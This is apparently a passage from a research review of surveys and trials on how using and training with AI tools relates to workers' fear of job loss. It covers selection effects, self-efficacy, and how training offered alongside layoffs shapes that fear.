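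Bracha and colleagues found a hump-shaped pattern rather than a U-shaped one. In their December 2025 survey, workers who had come into contact with AI rated how strongly they agreed that they had felt more productive since it was introduced. The estimates for worry and expectations adjust for income, industry, age, education and other characteristics.

| "I feel more productive at work" | Share of these workers | Worried about losing their job to AI | Faced new, unmanageable expectations |
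|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% |

Workers who saw no gain had generally not given AI any of their tasks. Those in the middle had given it some but gained little. For example, a copywriter's boss might buy an AI tool and double her quota, even though correcting its drafts takes her as long as writing her own. Bracha and colleagues suggest that such workers fear for their jobs because they feel they are falling behind. A habit of choosing the middle answer can't explain why worry peaked in this group, because a middle answer did not count as worry.

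The low rate of worry among the most productive workers is based on very few people. The panel has about 1,300 members, so 6% of it is at most 78 people, of whom about five were worried. The true share of worried workers in this group could easily be twice as high, though still well below that of the middle group.

The hump-shaped and U-shaped results are easier to reconcile at the low end than at the high end. Nearly half of the Boston Fed's workers saw no gain because AI hardly affected their work, whereas Anthropic interviewed only Claude users, so those at its low end had tried AI and lost time. At the high end, the most productive workers in the Boston Fed's study were calm, while the workers AI sped up most in Anthropic's were afraid. Perhaps feeling productive differs from getting faster. A lawyer who reviews contracts in half the time may wonder whether her firm needs half as many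 lawyers. If AI also lets her answer tax questions that she used to pass on to a colleague, she may feel more valuable. Among the interviewees who described how AI made them more productive, 48% mentioned doing new things and 40% mentioned speed.

### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict disappears once the studies' different questions and comparisons are set side by side.

| Distinction | Less fear among users | More fear among users | How much it explains |
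|---|---|---|---|
| General or own-job fear | Anthropic's Public Record, on job loss from AI in general | Makridis, on the respondent's own job | Some, but in EIG's survey users are calmer about both |
| Use at all or intensity of use | EIG, any use against none | Makridis, frequent use against occasional use | Some, but Finnish users are more afraid than non-users |
| Peripheral or core tasks | Esnaashari and colleagues, mostly emails and documents | Hartley and colleagues, more programming | Possibly much, but the surveys did not record which tasks were core |
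| Who keeps the gains | Bracha and colleagues, workers with large gains | Bracha and colleagues, workers with new demands and little gain | Possibly much, but the evidence is indirect |
| Attitude or forecast | EIG, whether AI is a threat or an opportunity | Makridis, whether technology will eliminate one's job | It fits most of the studies |

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same workers depending on whether they compare users with non-users or frequent users with occasional ones. Suppose that 30% of non-users, 12% of occasional users and 24% of frequent users fear for their jobs. Researchers making the first comparison would report that using AI lowers fear, and those making the second would report that frequent use doubles it. Real surveys don't always show this pattern, though. In the Hartley survey, people who did not use AI at work saw less risk than those who did.

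It probably matters whether AI takes over a chore or a task central to someone's job, as Selenko and colleagues argued about professional identity. But the delegators in the Economic Index Survey hand over whole tasks and are optimistic, so seeing AI do the work can't always be frightening. The fear may depend on who benefits when the work gets done faster.

A freelance translator who charges by the book and finishes twice as fast with AI tools can earn more or take Fridays off. If her agency halves its rates, she works as hard as before for the same money and knows the agency can cut them again. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which 51% of American workers thought AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, while 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers.

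Only about a quarter of the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed said who gained from their higher productivity. Most of those named themselves, and 10% said employers or clients were asking for and getting more work. Early-career workers were less likely than senior ones to say they benefited (60% against 80%), and they were much more worried about losing their jobs. That fits the idea that people fear AI less when they keep the gains, but young workers have other reasons to worry, such as weak hiring. Many of the interviewees in management jobs were entrepreneurs, who keep whatever AI saves them and have no boss who could replace them.

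However, workers can face higher demands and still be optimistic. More than half of the South African users in the public-sector survey said generative AI had raised what their employers expected of them, compared with fewer than 20% in the other regions. Yet South Africans were the most optimistic about AI in their field. They were younger than the other respondents and more often supervisors, which may explain some of their optimism.

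Distinguishing people's attitudes toward AI from their forecasts of job loss fits the most results. Users tend to give higher estimates than non-users of how likely technology is to replace people, and heavy users higher estimates than light ones. But users also tend to be more positive when researchers ask whether AI is worrying, threatening or promising. A programmer who uses AI all day can, for example, put her risk of losing her job at 25% and still call AI an opportunity.

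She might do so because she expects to find other work with her new skills, as the appraisal model would predict for someone who sees a greater threat but feels more able to cope. Or she might simply enjoy the technology, and so answer any question about whether AI is good or bad more favourably. Researchers could find out by asking the same people to estimate their probability of losing their job, how well they could cope, and how much they like new technology in general. The distinction is also less sharp in practice than in the table, because the Finnish question about a "threat" of replacement covers both how likely people think replacement is and how they feel about it.

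### Selection and reverse causation

None of these results shows that using AI changes how afraid a person is. Enthusiasts may start using it because they are not afraid, which would make users seem less fearful than non-users. Frightened workers may also practise more to keep up, so that heavy users seem more fearful. An employer that plans to cut staff may tell everyone to use AI, which would raise both use and fear even if using the tool did not itself cause fear.

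A single survey that compares users with non-users can't separate these possibilities. Esnaashari and colleagues acknowledge that optimists may be the ones who take up AI. Adjusting for age, education or industry, as Bracha and colleagues did, removes differences that researchers have measured, but they seldom measure outlook or an employer's plans. Ford reweighted his lighter users to match the heavy ones on measured characteristics, but he concedes that people who already connect AI with their own work may use it more for that reason.

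Anthropic's usage records show how people actually use Claude, so nobody can exaggerate or play down how much they delegate, but the records don't show why some people delegate more. To check whether enthusiasm explains the delegators' optimism, Anthropic adjusted for how long each person had used Claude, and the result barely changed. But length of use is a poor measure of enthusiasm. A cautious accountant who opened an account in 2023 may rarely trust Claude with anything, while someone who joined last month may delegate everything to it.

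Anthropic also sells the product it is studying, and gains if people believe that using AI relieves their fear. It has published results that don't help its case, including the finding that the users with the largest speed-ups are the most nervous, and an outside polling firm, YouGov, carried out the fieldwork for the Public Record. The commercial interest is more likely to affect which questions Anthropic asks and which explanations it puts first than the results. The two studies of Claude users also mostly miss people who tried Claude, found it upsetting and gave it up.

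The Gallup panel accounts best for differences in temperament because it surveys the same people repeatedly, so each worker's answers can be compared with their own earlier ones. This comparison needs people whose AI use changes, and the panel has many. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) reports that the share of frequent users among the panel's more than 30,000 employees grew from under 10% to over 27% between 2023 and early 2026.

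But a within-person comparison can't remove the effect of events that change use and fear together. Suppose a claims adjuster's employer buys an AI system and announces a review of staffing in the same week. By the next wave she uses AI every day and fears for her job, and the data look the same as if using AI had frightened her. With four waves in about three years, it is also hard to tell whether her fear or her use rose first. The Finnish survey partly avoids this problem, since her colleagues who don't use the system would have heard about the review too. But it can't remove the effect of differences in temperament, because its figures on AI use come from a single year.

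Only random assignment would deal with all of these problems at once. *Dear Diary* (2024), a randomised trial of AI coding tools in the workplace, asked participants at the start how far they agreed with the statement "I cannot be replaced by AI". If researchers asked everyone again some months later, and the answers had changed more among people given the tools than among the others, neither enthusiasm nor temperament could explain the difference.

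Such a trial would be harder to run today, because few programmers would agree to work without AI. Researchers could instead give all participants the same new tool and vary the terms on which they use it. A random half would get a written promise that they could spend any time they save on training or on work they choose. The others would have to take on more of their usual work. If fear rose only in the second group, the terms on which people use AI would matter more than how much they use it.

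## Whether training in AI tools lowers the fear

Advice on calming frightened staff usually recommends training, not just access to a chatbot. Boise State University's *Turning Fear into Fuel* (2025), for example, urges managers to make reskilling central to their AI budgets. American Management Association's *How Employees Are Reframing AI’s Impact on Their Jobs* (2026) claims that fear of replacement is already "dropping sharply" because of hands-on use and training. But the association sells training, and when Gallup asked its yearly question three months later, American workers' worry was at its highest level yet.

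The argument for training as a remedy has four premises:

1. Training in AI tools makes people more competent with them.
2. Greater competence raises their self-efficacy.
3. Greater self-efficacy lowers their fear for their own jobs.
4. The relief lasts as the tools improve.

Training calms people in this way only if the first three assumptions are true. If only the fourth is false, the effect lasts until the next AI model comes out.

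### Competence

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) defines competence with AI as giving a model precise instructions and checking its output. Studies of training seldom test these skills directly. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a randomised study of American adults, people who took a course in which they played the role of a language model rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than a control group did. But people who have just learned the vocabulary may overrate their skill.

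*Teaching Model Context Protocol, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and AI Agents* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a workplace. In autumn 2025, 83 employees of three South Korean hospitals took a 56-hour course over eight weeks. More than half were IT specialists, and the rest were clinicians, researchers, health information managers and administrative staff. They learned to connect AI models to hospital documents and to build AI agents, and spent most of the time on practical work. Eleven of the 12 teams presented working prototypes, one of which has been in pilot use since May 2026. However, each team was built around an existing IT unit and had a mentor for three to six hours a week, so a working prototype doesn't show what the members who weren't IT specialists could do alone.

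The main objection is that people's improved performance may come from the tool rather than from their own skill. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 improved students' answers to mathematical problems, but the same students later did worse without it than a control group. This matters less at work than in an exam, because an accountant will normally have the tool available. But she still has to notice when it misclassifies an expense, and she may get worse at this if she stops classifying expenses herself. The first premise is therefore more plausible for courses in which people practise checking AI's work than for courses that only show them its features.

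### Self-efficacy

The hospital staff felt much more capable after the course.

| Average score, from 1 to 5 | Before (83 people) | After (64 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy in AI knowledge | 2.34 | 3.40 |
| Ability to use AI in one's own job | 1.95 | 2.77 |
| Attitudes to AI, including concern about replacement | 3.79 | 3.77 |

Self-efficacy rose by 1.37 standard deviations, which is a very large increase. It would remain statistically significant even if the 19 people who skipped the second survey had gained nothing. But the study had no control group, and the employees might have learned something about AI that autumn without the training. They also remained below the middle of the scale in their ability to use AI in their own jobs, which is probably the ability that matters most to someone afraid of losing her job.

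Much shorter training can also raise confidence. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which hospital doctors in training compared AI answers and learned to appraise them. The share who were confident in their ability to do this rose from 60% to 80%, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 70% to 89%. A good course should make doctors both more confident in appraising AI and more wary of it.

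Better results don't always make people more confident. *Position* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of educational experiments in which ChatGPT improved students' performance but had no significant effect on their self-efficacy. This may be because people gain self-efficacy mainly from succeeding at something themselves, and students have little reason to take credit for an essay ChatGPT wrote. The hospital course consisted mostly of practice, which may be why it raised confidence more.

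Confidence can also depend on having the tool. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a small pilot study, students who had been writing with AI reported anxiety and uncertainty when they got less help from it. A copywriter whose confidence depends on AI may feel capable at work but believe that her value comes from the tool, so her confidence would do little to reassure her about her job.

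### Own-job fear

The first experiment to test how access to ChatGPT affects workers' worry about being replaced took place in January and February 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. Noy and Zhang gave 444 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks typical of their occupations (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and received guidance on using it, while the others signed up for an unrelated text editor. On the second task, people with access to ChatGPT took 37% less time and got better grades.

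Participants given access to ChatGPT also felt slightly more skilled than the control group, by 0.20 standard deviations (p = 0.06). Yet they worried more about AI replacing workers in their occupation, by 0.26 standard deviations, the opposite of what we would expect if self-efficacy lowers fear. Access also raised their optimism that AI would make such workers more productive, by 0.39 standard deviations, and their general optimism about AI, by 0.20.

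The question was about "workers in your occupation", so it did not measure participants' fear for their own jobs. The training was minimal and most participants had never used ChatGPT before, so the result mainly shows how people react to using it for the first time.

In a later version of the paper, which covers 453 people, Noy and Zhang report that all these differences had disappeared two weeks later and were still absent after two months. The frightened group may have calmed down, or the control group may have become more worried as its members heard about ChatGPT or tried it themselves. Regular use could still affect fear, because the study was unlikely to detect such an effect. After two months, 42% of the group given access had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group. Even if regular use lowered a person's worry by half a standard deviation, this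 15-point gap would make the groups differ by less than 0.08 standard deviations, far too little to detect with about 375 people.

No randomised trial published since then seems to have measured workers' fear for their own jobs before and after training in AI tools. The available studies use substitutes and show little change.

In the hospital study, scores on the scale that included concern about replacement stayed the same. Baek and colleagues point out that the volunteers already had very favourable attitudes, averaging 4.29 out of 5 on the six positively worded statements. But the average for all nine statements was 3.79, so the three negatively worded ones must have averaged about 2.8 (reverse-scored, so higher means less worried), which left plenty of room for improvement. If worry had fallen by half a point on all three, the overall average would have risen by only 0.17, and a study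 of this size would have detected that only a little more than half the time. The study could therefore have missed a moderate fall in worry.

When asked what had changed most for them, 14 of the 64 respondents mentioned more confidence or less fear. One wrote that "the vague fear I had has been resolved to some extent". The fear could have been of the technology itself, as many participants had never written code.

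*The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course* comes closer to measuring fear of replacement, because it scores anxiety about job replacement separately from anxiety about learning AI. Among 34 trainee teachers, replacement anxiety averaged 4.39 before the course and 4.32 after it. With so few people, the true change could range from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 0.43. The items, from Wang and Wang's scale, refer to "someone's" job, so they mostly measure fear about jobs in general.

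The evidence from surveys of nurses looks more favourable to training. In *Nurses’ AI training acceptance and tool usage*, nurses who had received AI training were less anxious about replacement than those who had not, but the less anxious may have been more willing to take the training. *Analysis of latent profiles and influencing factors of artificial intelligence anxiety*, a survey of newly recruited nurses, also links training to low anxiety, and suggests that training corrects the misconception that AI will replace nurses. If training works this way, it can calm only people whose fear of replacement is mistaken. A nurse who learns what AI can do will see that it can't turn a patient over in bed, but a translator who takes an equally good course may find that it can do most of her paid work.

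### Self-efficacy as a buffer

Training could also help by making people less afraid of the same amount of AI. Two Chinese studies examined whether self-efficacy protects workers in this way, and their results conflict.

Fu and Zhang (2026), in *The impact of artificial intelligence application on employees' job insecurity*, surveyed 411 employees and found a U-shaped relationship between AI use and job insecurity. Insecurity was lowest with moderate use and higher with heavy use. Among employees with more self-efficacy, moderate use was associated with a larger reduction in insecurity and heavy use with a smaller increase. The pattern was similar among employees with supportive, inspiring leaders.

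In *The forgotten middle*, Liu and Ye (2026) surveyed 392 employees of online retailers and found that greater use of AI was associated with more insecurity at every level of self-efficacy, but most strongly at the moderate level, where the slope was 0.44, compared with 0.30 at low and 0.28 at high. If this were right, a course that raised someone's self-efficacy from low to moderate could make her more afraid of AI.

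However, the figures in Liu and Ye's paper can't all be correct. They report that AI use correlates at 0.51 with insecurity and at 0.60 with self-efficacy, and that insecurity and self-efficacy correlate at −0.71. If the first two correlations are right, the third can't be lower than −0.39 in the same group of people. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the study is no reason to think that moderate confidence is dangerous.

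Fu and Zhang's result is more plausible but does not show that training would help. Their data come from questionnaires, and people may feel capable because their jobs are safe. Both studies also measured job insecurity in general, not people's fear for their own jobs.

A simpler reason to doubt the third premise is that feeling able to use a tool is different from feeling able to keep a job. Suppose an agency has ten translators and, with AI, enough work for six. If only one takes a course, she will probably be among the six. If all ten take it, four still lose their jobs, and each faces the same 40% risk as before. The course may even increase the number who lose their jobs, because trained translators finish faster. It could still lower a translator's fear by making her more attractive to other employers, so that losing her job would do her less harm, even though she is no less likely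 to lose it.

### When the tools improve

Skill with an AI tool can lose its value when the next version takes less skill to use. Suppose a paralegal takes a course on a tool that can't reliably handle long contracts. She learns to divide them into sections and write detailed instructions for each, which lets her review 12 contracts a day, twice as many as an untrained colleague. The next version can process a whole contract from a plain request. She now reviews 20 a day and her colleague reviews 18. Her output has risen, but her lead has shrunk from 100% to 11%, and she has lost most of the protection the course gave her.

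In the hospital course, several employees with no programming background wrote software for the first time by describing to an AI what they wanted, which shows how quickly the skill required to write software can fall. This helps a nurse with an idea for an app, but it might worry a programmer on the same team. Non-technical staff gained more self-efficacy than IT specialists, although they started from a lower level. Baek and colleagues do not report whether the two groups' concern about replacement changed differently.

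*From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (2025) cites research in which success with AI raised people's self-efficacy, but the rapid development of AI could undermine it because people felt pressure to keep improving their skills. Someone can therefore finish a course feeling confident and fall behind within months.

Defenders of training can reply that a good course also teaches judgement, which doesn't go out of date with each new version of a tool. The OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) concludes from experiments that the gains from generative AI depend partly on users' expertise and ability to evaluate its output. *Position* describes an experiment with management consultants in which AI improved their work on tasks within its abilities and made it worse on tasks beyond them. Being able to tell these tasks apart makes a consultant more valuable, whichever model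 they use.

Other experiments suggest that AI reduces the advantage of expertise. *Position* also cites a study of customer support agents in which AI raised productivity by 15% on average but by about 36% among novices. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, most professionals with access to ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those of its raw output.

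These were short, generic tasks that required no knowledge of a particular company. In the follow-up survey, about a third of those who did not use ChatGPT at work said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked such knowledge. In 2023 this was a good reason for a grant writer to feel safe. But the prototype the hospital is now piloting retrieves its own documents for an AI model, which supplies some of the missing knowledge. It is still hard to give the model responsibility for a decision or knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which donor dislikes being asked twice.

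Domain knowledge probably keeps its value longer than skill with a particular tool, though for fewer tasks as models improve. Heavy users of Claude believe that AI has raised the market value of their skills, but this is their own estimate from a single point in time. Researchers would have to follow trained workers through several generations of models to test the fourth premise.

### Kinds of training

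According to a UK government briefing, many workers learn about AI through trial and error, colleagues and online videos, and less often through structured training linked to their jobs. In the United States, only about a third of workers told Jobs for the Future that they had the training and resources they needed to use AI at work.

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, compared two courses among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. One group had a standard tutorial on the features of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" by giving it context and refining its answers over several rounds. The second group produced more of the very best documents, and its beliefs about AI improved more during the session.

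The researchers, who work at Microsoft, warn against reading much into either result. The first group trained in the morning and the second in the afternoon. Before its training, the second group had to complete a task under a strict procedure for using AI in pairs, which 77 people could not follow because they failed to connect with their partners. The second group's beliefs probably improved only because people were recovering from this experience. All participants then wrote a reply to concerns about AI at Gap, including job losses, but the study did not measure whether they feared losing their own jobs.

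Training can also let workers redesign their jobs. For the master's thesis *Crafting the AI-Integrated Workplace*, van Ingen (2025) developed a 14-day online course in which employees identified tasks where AI could help, looked for support and simplified their work. Compared with 33 people who had no training, the 28 who completed the course used AI more often, did more to streamline their work and found AI better suited to their tasks. The course's effectiveness depended partly on how visibly their supervisors supported AI.

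This approach seems more likely than a tutorial to reduce fear, because people choose which tasks to hand over and can keep those their professional identity depends on. But van Ingen did not measure job insecurity, and about two-thirds of the training group dropped out, compared with a third of the control group. The finding about tasks also disappeared when the analysis included eight people who had taken the course after first serving as controls.

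Nobody seems to have compared voluntary with compulsory training in a trial that measures fear. The hospital employees volunteered, and some clinicians and researchers used their annual leave to attend. Such volunteers probably already expect AI to help them. A colleague whose manager sends her on the same course may conclude that her skills are no longer good enough. Giuntella and colleagues (2026), in *Making Workers AI Ready*, plan to test part of this with about 3,000 American workers. Half will read that they can choose whether to use AI in a writing or coding task and that their choice won't affect their pay. The researchers will measure how capable people feel during the task and may also ask whether they expect AI to displace workers.

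The same team's trial of short online lessons, *Skills, Mindsets, and AI*, will compare a seven-minute guide to writing prompts with a video on the history of AI. Its main outcomes include self-efficacy and attitudes to AI, but not fear for one's own job. With about 200 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, which would be large for a seven-minute lesson. Adding one question about how likely participants think they are to lose their jobs to AI would make it the first direct test of the third premise.

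### Training offered beside layoffs

Workers can also infer something about their employer's plans from the training it offers. A company may train its staff because it expects to grow, or because it plans to cut jobs and needs the remaining people to do more. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that a claims adjuster thinks there is a 20% chance that her company plans to cut her department. She believes that 80% of companies with such plans would offer AI training, compared with 40% of the others, and that 60% of companies with such plans would already have laid people off elsewhere, compared with 10% of the others.

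| What she learns | Chance that her company plans to cut her department |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| It offers AI training | 33% |
| It has laid people off in another department | 60% |
| Both | 75% |

When a company offers AI training alongside layoffs, the offer itself makes a worker more afraid before the course starts. She already thought her job was likely to be cut, and now she thinks it very likely, so the course has to make up for that added fear. If participants have to identify which of their tasks AI could take over, she may also suspect that she is helping to choose which jobs will go. Employees at Gap, for instance, began their training day by writing an AI adoption plan for their own part of the business. At a company that had just laid people off, employees could see the same exercise as a request to justify the next layoffs.

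A promise about jobs could reverse this if companies planning cuts would be unlikely to make it. Suppose the adjuster doesn't know whether there have been layoffs elsewhere in the company, and the company offers the training with a contractual guarantee of no dismissals because of AI for two years. If 5% of companies planning cuts would sign this, compared with 50% of the others, her estimate of the chance that her company plans cuts falls from 33% to about 5%. Boise State University suggests replacing "AI will replace us" with "AI will redefine us", but a slogan would not have this effect, because a company planning cuts could use it as easily as any other.

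The evidence on whether what employers tell their staff affects fear is indirect. Columbia Business School reports that firms exposed to AI sought AI skills even as they cut hiring, and recommends telling people clearly how their roles will change and which skills the firm will value. Gallup also finds less fear among employees who feel supported at work. To separate the effect of training from that of a guarantee, an employer could randomly assign departments to be offered training, a guarantee, both or neither. It could then ask all employees about their perceived risk of replacement before the offer, after the training and after a new AI model is released.
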